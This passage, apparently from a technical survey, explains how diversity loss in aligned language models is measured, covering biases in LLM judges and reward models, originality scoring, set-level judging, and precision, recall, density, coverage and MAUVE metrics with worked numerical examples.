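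Across all 750 responses, scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.43 for a GPT-4o judge and 0.46 for a Tülu 3 reward model. Among the 123 responses that people disagreed about most, the correlations fell to 0.37 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for the reward model. For pairs of responses, GPT-4o's correlation fell further, from 0.24 across all 500 pairs to 0.05 across the 400 most disputed. The correlations also fell among responses that people rated as similar in quality. Jiang and colleagues conclude that current methods rely on a single, shared idea of quality and don't account for the variety of people's preferences.

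Some of this drop would happen with any judge. When people disagree about a response, its average rating tends towards the middle of the scale, so the averages in a disputed group are closer together and harder to rank. If the spread of human averages halved and the judge's errors stayed the same size, a correlation of 0.43 would fall to about 0.23.

The experiment also didn't measure how unusual the responses were, and people can disagree about an ordinary joke, so it doesn't show that judges mark down unusual answers. It does show that automatic scores are least reliable for close or disputed cases, which matters because training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in probability. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the same paper's evidence that models' outputs are highly uniform, but does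 not examine its comparison with human raters.

### A preference for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of unusualness more directly. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. They measured how typical each response was by its average log-probability per token under a base model.

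Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. Each one-standard-deviation increase in a response's typicality relative to the alternative multiplied its odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 when typicality was measured with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B, and by 1.47 with those from GLM 4.5. Moving from one standard deviation less typical than the alternative to one standard deviation more typical raised a response's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and connect it to psychological research showing that people like things that are familiar and easy to process.

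They model the reward as the response's true value plus a bonus for typicality:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

(The full version also has a noise term, which cancels out.) With this reward, the optimum of the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

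Among answers of equal true value, the bonus has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, and the proportions of A, B, C and D change from 62.5%, 25%, 10% and 2.5% to about 84%, 13%, 2% and 0.1%. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, because it would reproduce the raters' bias exactly.

The size of the effect is less certain. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ at 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, but it uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For 100-token responses, the equivalent $\alpha$ is one hundredth as large. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent would be 6.7 for one-token answers but only 1.06 for 100-token answers, which would hardly change the proportions.

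It is also unclear how much of the preference is bias. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete, and clear writing may also be more probable. In a second test, five base models gave a higher probability to the preferred response in about 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets, but the test did not control for quality, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets. The HelpSteer result is reasonable evidence that human raters prefer typical text, but it doesn't show that the preference is entirely bias.

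Typicality bias may push models towards uniform outputs without determining how varied those outputs are. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve this bias, but finds that some models are more varied than their target distribution, depending on the model and dataset.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) looked for a related bias in reward models, using responses from 24 language models. It measured how much more probable each response was under one particular model than under a panel of others. The scores of every reward model tested correlated weakly but significantly with this measure. Comparing with a panel largely removes the effect of general typicality, so the finding concerns the styles of particular models. The reward models favoured some of these styles and penalised others, so a good response can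 score lower because it resembles a particular model's style.

### Judging originality

An evaluator could score outputs for originality instead of general quality. One risk is that automatic raters can rank ideas differently from human raters, as *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026) shows. Human raters gave the highest originality scores to ideas from the more creative people in the study, followed by ChatGPT-4o's ideas and then those of the less creative people. Three automatic raters, including ChatGPT-4o, scored ChatGPT-4o's ideas above those of both human groups.

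The order changed when the raters scored only the core of each idea, without the elaboration. The automatic raters then ranked the more creative people first, and the mean score for ChatGPT-4o's ideas fell from 3.49 to 2.06. Much of the model's apparent originality had come from extra detail, so removing that detail before scoring is a simple and useful correction.

Other results are more encouraging. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) used a language model to judge answers to a creativity test that asks for alternative uses of everyday objects. For originality, the judge's rank correlation with human scores was about 95% of the correlation between two human raters. On a stricter measure of agreement, the figure was 84%, and the results for usefulness and surprise were lower. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators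 about which of two research proposals was more original in 43 of 60 cases. That is better than chance, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 83%.

How well a language model's scores agree with human ratings depends heavily on the task. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a model's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the average of three human raters when the task was to reproduce a target image, but only 0.16 when the task was to invent an acronym and the raters judged how funny it was. People often disagree about humour, and a model can't be expected to agree with them more than they agree with one another.

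Language models can evidently recognise some originality when instructed to look for it. But an average originality score, like an average quality score, doesn't measure how much a model's answers differ from one another, so a model that gives everyone the same brilliant answer will get the highest possible score.

### What per-output judgments do better

Judging outputs one at a time can show whether each is acceptable, which a measure of variety cannot. A judge who knows cocktails would reject a Margarita offered as a rum cocktail. Judges can also locate an error within a response. Song describes a move from judging a long response as a whole to judging its individual steps, so that one mistake in a proof doesn't count against every correct line.

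They also need far fewer samples. If 20% of a model's responses are unacceptable, 14 responses have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Answer D makes up 2.5% of the filtered distribution, so it takes 119 responses to have the same chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who suspects that a model has lost D needs at least that many responses before D's absence is strong evidence. For serious harms, such as giving a user working instructions for a weapon, a single example may be enough to justify action, however varied the model's other answers are.

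Measures of the whole distribution also depend on judging individual outputs, because otherwise they would count nonsense as part of the range worth keeping. *Breaking Homogeneity* therefore checks whether each proposed use of an object is valid before measuring how much the uses differ.

A judge's bias can therefore carry over into those measures. Suppose the pass mark is 7.5 and a judge takes one point off D for being unusual. D's score falls from 8 to 7, so the filter removes it and its loss goes unnoticed. With a pass mark of 6, the lost point would make no difference. Pass-or-fail judgments ignore small differences in score among acceptable answers, which judges measure least reliably. A fairly low pass mark is usually safer than a graded score for deciding which outputs a model should keep.

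### Judging sets of outputs

An intermediate method is to show the judge several responses to the same prompt and ask how good they are as a set. The score can then depend on how the responses relate to one another. Suppose half of a model's users rate answer A at 9 and answer B at 5, while the other half do the reverse. Both answers average 7, so the model's average rating is 7 however often it gives each one. But if each user sees both and picks a favourite, everyone gets an answer they rate 9.

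The linearity argument no longer applies, because the value of an answer depends on what else is in the set. If an evaluator draws five responses and counts the distinct answers, the filtered distribution averages 2.3, the collapsed model 1.2 and the model that always outputs A 1. This reverses their ranking by average quality. The set's score must depend on more than the sum of its members' scores, since adding up five quality ratings would make it linear again.

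*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested two models, with four prompts each, on simple questions that have many valid answers. Each model listed answers, and the paper measured coverage, here the share of the valid answers that a list included. With one answer per list, all eight combinations of model and prompt scored 6.09%. With up to 50 answers per list, they scored between 68% and 90%. An evaluator who looked at only one answer from each combination would have found no difference between them.

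Training on sets of responses requires a way to assign credit to each one. *Forty Shades of Blue* discusses a method called DQO, which gives every response in a group the same reward for the group's diversity, so a duplicate is rewarded for variety that the other responses provide. The paper's own method, MoDA, avoids this with a nearest-neighbour reward that gives near-duplicates almost nothing. Superficial differences can also earn such rewards, so MoDA penalises excessive length, replies in the wrong language and formatting errors. The trained model's average score on seven general benchmarks rose by 10.3 percentage points, so greater variety did not reduce ordinary ability in this case.

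Evaluators can also learn how varied a set of responses is by judging each one separately, if they record what it says instead of how good it is. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label what time was compared to in each of 750 metaphors from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, a sculptor in 18.4%, and many other images appeared less often. The labels overlap because 132 responses offered several metaphors to choose from. Of the 617 responses that gave only one, 85.1% used a river. An evaluator has to decide whether a model that lists five metaphors in one response is more varied than a model that gives one per response.

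Small sets of responses are a poor way to detect the loss of rare answers. If the filtered distribution lost D and kept the other answers in the same proportions, the average number of distinct answers in five draws would fall only from 2.28 to 2.18. Larger sets are more sensitive, but people soon tire of reading them. A judge who sees only the model's responses may not think of the missing answers, so finding them requires a reference distribution.

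## Precision, recall, density and coverage: definitions and calculation

Several of the measures that compare a model's outputs with a reference distribution came from image generation. The usual score in that field is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network turns real and generated images into embeddings, and FID measures the distance between the two sets using the average and spread of each. A large distance may mean that the generated images look wrong, that some kinds of image are missing, or both.

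Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, compared two generators of handwritten digits that both had an FID of 49. One drew clear digits but only some of the ten, while the other drew all ten badly. In a more controlled test, they compared a reference set of images from five categories with two other sets, one missing a category and one with an extra category. The two sets again had similar FIDs. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore proposed two measures, precision and recall, named after measures used in document search. In document search, precision is the share of results that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search retrieves.

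### The precision-recall curve

Let $P$ be the reference distribution and $Q$ the model's output distribution. Sajjadi and colleagues look for a component $\mu$ that both contain:

$$P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\nu_P, \qquad Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\nu_Q$$

Here $\mu$, $\nu_P$ and $\nu_Q$ are distributions. $\nu_P$ is the part of the reference that the model misses, and $\nu_Q$ is the part of the model's output that the reference does not account for. If the two distributions can be split this way, the model has precision $\alpha$ at recall $\beta$.

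Different choices of $\mu$ give different pairs of values, so the result is a curve. Sajjadi and colleagues prove that the best pairs come from a simple formula, with one pair for each positive number $\lambda$:

$$\alpha(\lambda) = \sum_y \min\big(\lambda P(y),\, Q(y)\big), \qquad \beta(\lambda) = \frac{\alpha(\lambda)}{\lambda}$$

Large values of $\lambda$ favour precision and small values favour recall.

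In the earlier example, the filtered distribution gave answers A, B, C and D with probabilities of 62.5%, 25%, 10% and 2.5%, and the collapsed model gave A 95% of the time and B 5%. At $\lambda = 1$ the two distributions overlap by 62.5 percentage points on A and 5 on B, so precision and recall are both 0.675. The table also includes a nearly collapsed model, which gives A 94.8% of the time, B 5%, and C and D 0.1% each.

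| $\lambda$ | Collapsed: precision | Collapsed: recall | Nearly collapsed: precision | Nearly collapsed: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.52 | 1.000 | 0.658 | 1.000 | 0.658 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.875 | 0.177 | 0.885 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.875 | 0.010 | 1.000 |

In the first row, $\mu$ is the collapsed model itself, so precision is 1. It contains so much A that it can make up only 65.8% of the reference. In the third row, $\mu$ is the reference restricted to A and B. It makes up 87.5% of the reference but only 17.5% of the collapsed model, which rarely gives B. The nearly collapsed model has almost the same curve until the last row, where its recall reaches 1 at a precision of 1%.

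*Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (Simon, Webster and Rabin, 2019) extended the definition to distributions with infinitely many possible outcomes, and connected the curve to the errors of a classifier that guesses which distribution a sample came from. In the example, one of the best classifiers attributes every A to the collapsed model and everything else to the reference. It is wrong about 62.5% of the reference's answers and 5% of the model's. These error rates add up to 67.5%, which is both the precision and the recall at $\lambda = 1$. If the two distributions were identical, no classifier could get the sum below 100%.

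Nobody knows the probabilities for images, so Sajjadi and colleagues embed samples from both distributions, sort them into 20 clusters of similar images, and treat each cluster as a single answer. They then count the real and generated images in each cluster and apply the formula. Because the clustering starts from random positions, they repeat it several times and average the curves. They also tried the method on sentences from five topics, and recall rose as they added topics to the set under test.

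To compare hundreds of models, they reduce each curve to two numbers, using a weighted average of precision $p$ and recall $r$:

$$F_b = \frac{(1+b^2)\,p\,r}{b^2 p + r}$$

$F_8$ weights recall much more heavily than precision, and $F_{1/8}$ does the reverse. Each score is the maximum over all points on the curve. The collapsed model has an $F_{1/8}$ of 0.99 and an $F_8$ of 0.82. The nearly collapsed model has an $F_8$ of 0.83, a small increase that fits the small difference between the two models.

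### Precision and recall as shares of a support

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, argued that the two ends of the curve are enough. The highest precision on the curve is the share of the model's outputs that the reference could also produce, and the highest recall is the share of the reference that the model could produce:

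$$\text{precision} = Q(\operatorname{Supp} P), \qquad \text{recall} = P(\operatorname{Supp} Q)$$

$\operatorname{Supp}$ stands for the support, the set of outputs with probability above zero. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) adopted these definitions for language models in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*.

The collapsed model has a precision of 1, because the filtered distribution contains both of its answers. Its recall is 0.875, because A and B make up 87.5% of the filtered distribution. The nearly collapsed model has a precision and recall of 1. Its recall would still be 1 if it gave C and D only once in a billion responses.

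This is a serious limitation for language models, which normally give every token some probability. Unless the software discards the least likely tokens, a model's support contains every possible text, so its true recall is 1 whatever the reference. Precision is still informative if the reference is the filtered distribution, because it is then the share of the model's outputs that are acceptable. An evaluator would get the same figure by passing or failing the outputs one at a time.

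Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024), in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, make the same point with two bell curves of equal width. Both curves extend forever in each direction, so the true precision and recall are 1 even if their centres are a million units apart. Estimates from samples fall as the curves separate, and researchers have treated this as a success. Sykes and colleagues attribute the fall to two flaws that offset each other. The definition ignores the shift, and the estimate does not match the definition.

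*A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (Sykes, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes a reference made of random noise images and a generator that always produces slight variations of one photograph of a dog. Random noise could in principle produce any image, including the dog, so the generator's precision is 1. The paper recommends reporting the whole precision-recall curve, but most later measures estimate only its ends. Such an estimate of recall is best read as the share of the reference that lies near the model's usual outputs, which is useful but differs from the quantity the formula defines.

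### Estimating a support from samples

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also had a practical objection to clustering. When a generator produces many similar images, those images can fill a cluster that contains no real images, and the method then reports low precision even if the images look good. They tested this with four versions of StyleGAN, a face generator, using a setting that restricts it to more typical images. The most restricted version produced good but very similar faces, and the clustering method gave it the lowest precision. An evaluator studying collapse needs a method that measures precision correctly even when outputs are very similar.

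Their alternative estimates the two supports separately. The calculation has five steps:

1. Collect samples from the reference and the same number of outputs from the model.
2. Turn every sample into an embedding, which is a point in a space with many dimensions.
3. Around each reference point, draw a sphere that just reaches its $k$th nearest neighbour among the other reference points. Together, these neighbourhoods are the estimate of the reference's support.
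4. Count the share of model outputs that fall in at least one of these neighbourhoods. This is the precision.
5. Draw neighbourhoods around the model outputs in the same way, and count the share of reference points that fall in at least one. This is the recall.

Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the reference points and $y_1, \dots, y_M$ the model outputs. Let $r_k(x_i)$ be the distance from $x_i$ to its $k$th nearest neighbour among the other reference points, and $s_k(y_j)$ the distance from $y_j$ to its $k$th nearest neighbour among the other outputs. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\exists$ means "there is at least one".

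$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, i: \|y_j - x_i\| \le r_k(x_i)\big]$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, j: \|x_i - y_j\| \le s_k(y_j)\big]$$

A larger $k$ makes the neighbourhoods bigger and raises both estimates, eventually to 1. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose $k=3$ with 50,000 images from each source because this usually kept the estimates from saturating at 0 or 1. With these settings, the most restricted version of StyleGAN had high precision and low recall, as expected.

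Le Bronnec and colleagues use 4,000 texts from each source and $k=4$. They embed each text with GPT-2 Large, an older language model, then keep only the main directions in which the embeddings vary, which together account for 90% of the variation. The estimates level off at about 3,000 texts.

### An example on a line

The calculation works the same way in one dimension as in the hundreds that real embeddings have. Suppose the reference points are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model outputs are 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 and 5, and $k$ is 1. Each reference point's neighbourhood then extends as far as the nearest other reference point.

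| Reference point | Radius | Neighbourhood | Model outputs inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 | none |
| 10 | 7 | 3 to 17 | 5 |

All four outputs fall in at least one neighbourhood, so the precision is 1. The output at 5 counts only because the reference point at 10 is so isolated that its neighbourhood reaches to 3.

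For recall, the neighbourhoods are centred on the model outputs. The outputs at 1.3, 1.4 and 1.6 are so close together that their neighbourhoods extend only 0.1 or 0.2 in each direction and contain no reference points. The output at 5 is 3.4 from its nearest neighbour, so its neighbourhood runs from 1.6 to 8.4 and contains the reference points at 2 and 3. Recall is therefore 0.4, because the neighbourhoods contain two of the five reference points.

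Oddly, all of the recall comes from the stray output at 5, and none from the three outputs in the middle of the reference points. If the reference point at 10 were missing, the output at 5 would fall outside every neighbourhood and precision would drop to 0.75.

### Density and coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, identified this sensitivity to outliers as the main weakness of the method. An isolated reference point can raise precision by causing bad outputs to be counted as good. An isolated output can raise recall. This second problem is worse in practice because generators often produce outputs unlike any others. They tested this by adding the most isolated tenth or so of StyleGAN's images to the rest. Many of these images were distorted, but recall rose by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms.

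They proposed two replacements, both of which use only the neighbourhoods around reference points. Density replaces precision. It counts how many neighbourhoods each output falls in, instead of whether it falls in any:

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\|y_j - x_i\| \le r_k(x_i)\big]$$

Coverage replaces recall. The items it counts here are reference points, and it gives the share whose neighbourhood contains at least one output:

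$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, j: \|y_j - x_i\| \le r_k(x_i)\big]$$

The last column of the table above lists seven outputs, counting repeats. Dividing this total by the number of outputs, four, gives a density of 7/4 = 1.75. Three of the five rows list at least one output, so coverage is 3/5 = 0.6.

Density can exceed 1. If the model and the reference have the same distribution, the expected density is exactly 1, because each output has a $k/N$ chance of falling in any given neighbourhood. Outputs concentrated where the reference is densest raise it, as the three middle outputs do here. A high density therefore shows that outputs are typical of the reference, and a model can raise it by dropping its less typical outputs.

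The expected coverage of a perfect model also has an exact formula. Take one reference point and rank all the other points, both reference points and outputs, by their distance from it. If the two distributions are identical, every order is equally likely. The point goes uncovered only if its $k$ nearest neighbours are all reference points, so the expected coverage is

$$1 - \frac{(N-1)(N-2)\cdots(N-k)}{(M+N-1)(M+N-2)\cdots(M+N-k)}$$

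When the two distributions are identical and the samples are large and equal in size, expected coverage approaches $1 - 1/2^k$. Naeem and colleagues chose $k=5$ and 10,000 samples from each source, so that a perfect model would score about 0.97. Precision and recall have no such formula. For samples from two identical distributions in 64 dimensions, Naeem and colleagues measured precision of 0.68 and recall of 0.67, but density of 1.06 and coverage of 0.97.

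In the example on the line, the formula gives a perfect model an expected coverage of only 0.5. The example's model scores higher, at 0.6, even though three of its four outputs are nearly the same. Coverage means little with so few points and $k=1$, and even in a large study it needs to be compared with a perfect model's expected score.

Coverage also responds better than recall to a gradual loss of variety. Naeem and colleagues simulated a distribution with ten groups and moved probability from the other nine to the first. Recall barely changed until the first group had 90% of the samples, whereas coverage fell steadily. Recall can stay high because a few outputs in a shrinking group can have neighbourhoods large enough to include most of that group's reference points. Coverage falls because those few outputs can land in only some of the small neighbourhoods around the reference points.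 Coverage from a finite sample therefore depends partly on how often the model gives each kind of answer, even though a neighbourhood needs only one output to count as covered.

### One radius for every reference point

Density and coverage solve the problem of isolated outputs, but isolated reference points still have large neighbourhoods. On the line, the reference point at 10 counts as covered because of an output at 5, even though that output is closer to the reference points at 1, 2 and 3 than to 10.

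An isolated reference point in a set of images may be a bad photograph that can be ignored, whereas in a collection of acceptable texts it may be an unusual but legitimate answer, a minority opinion or a rare style. Alignment training is most likely to remove these outputs, and their neighbourhoods are the easiest to hit by accident.

The fixed-radius variant gives every reference point a neighbourhood of the same size. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, use it to compare language models with human writing. They find the distance from each human text to its 15th nearest neighbour among the other human texts, and take the median of these distances as the radius $\varepsilon$ for all of them. They then calculate two shares:

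$$\text{fixed-radius coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\min_j \|x_i - y_j\| \le \varepsilon\Big]$$

$$\text{in-boundary rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\Big[\min_i \|x_i - y_j\| \le \varepsilon\Big]$$

Coverage is the share of human texts with a model output nearby. The in-boundary rate is the share of model outputs with a human text nearby, which makes it a fixed-radius version of precision. Yang and colleagues illustrate both with uses for a rope. The four human answers are "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". The model suggests lassoing cattle, creating a swing and using the rope as a lash. Its first suggestion is close to both answers about lassoing and its second is close to the swing answer, but none is close to the belt answer, so coverage is 3/4. The lash is not close to any human answer, so the in-boundary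 rate is 2/3.

On the line, the distances from the reference points to their nearest neighbours are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7. The median is 1, which the outlier does not affect. With a radius of 1, the outputs cover only the reference points at 1 and 2, so coverage falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The output at 5 is outside the boundary because it is two units from the nearest reference point, and the other three outputs are inside.

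The next table shows what happens if the fourth output moves from 5 to 10, exactly matching the isolated reference point, or if the model never produces a fourth output.

| Measure | Fourth output at 5 | Fourth output at 10 | No fourth output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Density | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Coverage | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fixed-radius coverage | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
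| In-boundary rate | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

Precision, density and coverage are the same whether the model produces the rare answer or a stray output far from it. Recall differs between the two cases, but it also rises for the stray output. Only fixed-radius coverage rises for the rare answer and stays the same for the stray one. Density is highest when the model produces neither.

Park and Kim (2023), in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, also use a single radius, but replace the sharp boundary with a score that fades with distance. For an output $y$ and radius $R$, the score is

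$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \min\left(1, \frac{\|y - x_i\|}{R}\right)$$

An output that coincides with a reference point scores 1, and one that is farther than $R$ from every reference point scores 0. This version of precision is the average score over all outputs, and recall swaps the roles of the outputs and the reference points. $R$ is 1.2 times the mean distance from a reference point to its $k$th nearest neighbour. In the example on the line, with $k=1$, $R$ is 2.64. Each of the three middle outputs scores about 0.99 and the output at 5 scores 0.24, for an average of 0.80. The isolated point at 10 raises $R$ because $R$ is based on a mean. Without that point, $R$ would be 1.2 and the output at 5 would score 0.

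Sykes and colleagues likewise note that a fixed radius helps stop outliers from inflating the estimated support. But it can also miss good outputs in naturally varied kinds of writing, where good examples lie far apart. If the reference point at 10 represents such a style, an output at 8.5 might be a good example of it. Coverage with individual radii would count that output as a match, but the fixed radius of 1 would not.

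Yang and colleagues correct for this by comparing the model with people. They randomly split the human texts into two equal sets, use one as the reference, and measure how much of it the other covers. In their three tasks, the second set covered between 88% and 90% of the reference on average. They divide the model's coverage by this figure, so the model is not penalized for missing reference texts that a fresh sample of people would also miss. This corrects only the total, so an evaluator checking whether a model has lost a particular rare style would need to make the same comparison for texts in that style alone. Yang and colleagues also tried individual radii, and their overall comparison between models and people gave the same result.

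### MAUVE and the return to a single number

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) compares generated text with human text and distinguishes two kinds of error. A model makes a type I error when it often produces text that people would be unlikely to write, which resembles a loss of precision. It makes a type II error when it fails to produce text that people plausibly would write, which resembles a loss of recall.

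Kullback–Leibler divergence could measure both, with $D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$ for type I errors and $D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ for type II. But either divergence can be infinite, as the second is for the collapsed model. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each distribution with a mixture of the two:

$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q$$

Here $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the reference's share of the mixture. Since the mixture contains everything that $P$ or $Q$ does, both divergences are finite. MAUVE turns them into a pair of values between 0 and 1:

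$$\Big( e^{-c\, D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R_\lambda)},\;\; e^{-c\, D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, R_\lambda)} \Big)$$

The values fall as the errors grow, and the constant $c$ sets how quickly. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the pairs trace a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. The score is 1 only if the two distributions are identical.

An equal mixture of the collapsed model and the filtered distribution gives A 78.75% of the time, B 15%, C 5% and D 1.25%. The collapsed model's divergence from this mixture is 0.12 and the filtered distribution's is 0.07. With $c=5$, the value that Pillutla and colleagues recommend, these divergences give the point (0.54, 0.71) on the curve. The area under the curve is about 0.68, compared with about 0.70 for the nearly collapsed model. The two models therefore have similar MAUVE scores, whereas recall as a share of the support is 0.875 for the collapsed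 model and 1 for the nearly collapsed one.

With real text, Pillutla and colleagues estimate the probabilities by clustering, much as Sajjadi and colleagues did with images. They embed human and generated texts with GPT-2 Large, sort them together into 500 clusters, and use the share of each source's texts that falls in each cluster as the probability. In their main experiments they generated 5,000 texts from each model. The number of clusters and the value of $c$ affect the score but hardly affect how models rank. When people compared texts from eight combinations of GPT-2 model and sampling method, their ranking of how human the texts seemed had a correlation of 0.95 with MAUVE's ranking.

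That makes MAUVE useful for deciding which of several models is closest to human writing overall. But its single score doesn't show which of the two kinds of error a model makes. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ swaps the two coordinates of every point and leaves the area unchanged, so a model that covers half of the reference would get the same score if the model and the reference changed places.

Le Bronnec and colleagues use news articles to show that two sets with different faults can have almost identical MAUVE scores. Their reference contains world news and sport. One test set contains only world news, so it lacks half of the reference. The other contains equal numbers of articles on world news, sport, business and technology, so half of it is on topics outside the reference. If each topic formed its own cluster and the reference were evenly split, both sets would have a MAUVE score of about 0.28,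 but the first would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and the second a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

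## What precision and recall show about aligned language models

Le Bronnec and colleagues were the first to apply precision and recall to language models on a large scale. They compared eleven models: Llama 2 in three sizes, each as a base model and an RLHF-trained chat model; Mistral 7B and its instruction-tuned version; Vicuna, which is Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on open-source instruction data; and two Pythia base models. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral had higher precision and lower recall than their base models.

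### Continuing web articles

Le Bronnec and colleagues ran their main test on WebText, a collection of web articles. They gave each base model the first ten words of an article to continue. They gave the chat models an instruction to continue the text, followed by the first nine words, and made the tenth word the start of the answer. This kept the chat models from opening with a phrase such as "Sure! Here is". They then compared 4,000 continuations from each model with 4,000 real articles, using GPT-2 Large embeddings. Generating the texts for all their experiments took about 4,200 hours of processor time. Once the embeddings exist, computing precision and recall takes less than five seconds on a laptop.

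The difference between base and chat models is unlikely to be sampling noise. Across repeated runs with new outputs and new reference articles, the standard deviation was about 0.02 for precision and 0.01 for recall, clearly smaller than the gap between the two groups. Larger models also had higher recall than smaller ones.

On the same texts, base and chat models had similar MAUVE scores. The test with news articles showed that MAUVE doesn't distinguish a loss of precision from a loss of recall, so a rise in one can offset a fall in the other. The $F_8$ and $F_{1/8}$ scores were not much better, because they correlated strongly with each other and both followed precision more closely than recall.

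Recall also correlated with simpler diversity scores that count repeated words and phrases. This is reassuring, but it suggests that a chat model could also lose recall by writing more uniformly, even if it still wrote about every topic in the reference. As the example on a line showed, outputs that are very alike have small neighbourhoods, which contain few reference points.

The sampling settings also affect recall. The Llama 2 models ran at a temperature of 0.6 with nucleus sampling, which at each step kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. The base and chat versions had the same settings, so the comparison between them is fair, but the settings narrowed both models' output distributions. In a later test on stories at a temperature of 1, Verine and colleagues found that a 90% nucleus alone cut recall from 0.086 to 0.058. Without these restrictions,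 the gap between the base and chat models could well be larger or smaller.

### Biographies and examples in the prompt

In the second task, the models wrote biographies. The reference set was 6,637 summaries from Wikipedia biographies that the site's editors had rated as good or better, and the prompt included a varying number of them as examples. Chat models again had lower recall than base models, but their recall rose strongly with more examples, then levelled off. Precision rose with more examples for both kinds of model.

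So users can recover some of the missing range by giving a chat model varied examples. It is harder to tell how much of that range the model had kept, because the examples add variety of their own.

Some of the biographies show what affects the scores. With one example in the prompt, Mistral's instruction-tuned model wrote about Albert Einstein and then about Marie Curie again and again. Its recall was low, as expected, but so was its precision, because few of the reference biographies are about scientists. With eleven examples, the base version of Llama 2 7B wrote about a German philologist, a Scottish footballer, a Ukrainian defender and an American rapper. This model had high recall and low precision. Its biography of the footballer contradicts itself, giving 1995 as the year of death but also describing the footballer helping to manage a club to promotion in 2007.

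Neither precision nor recall measures factual accuracy. One of the Curie biographies wrongly states that she won the Nobel Prize twice in the same field, but it would probably have counted towards precision if the reference had included a few real biographies of her. Precision measures closeness to the reference, which is often a sign of quality but can't replace a judgment of it.

### Using one model as the reference for another

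In the third task, the models followed 50 creative instructions, such as "Write a ghost story". This task had no human reference, so Le Bronnec and colleagues used the outputs of one chat model as the reference for the others.

| Model | Precision against Llama 2 70B Chat | Recall against Llama 2 70B Chat | Precision against Mistral 7B Instruct | Recall against Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
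| Llama 2 70B Chat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nearly all of Mistral's texts were close to something the largest Llama model wrote, but about a sixth of the Llama model's texts were not close to anything Mistral wrote. A third of Vicuna's texts also fell outside Mistral's range. Aligned models evidently differ in the range of texts they can write, but alignment training may not be the reason, because the comparison included no base models.

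### How much of the loss is assistant style?

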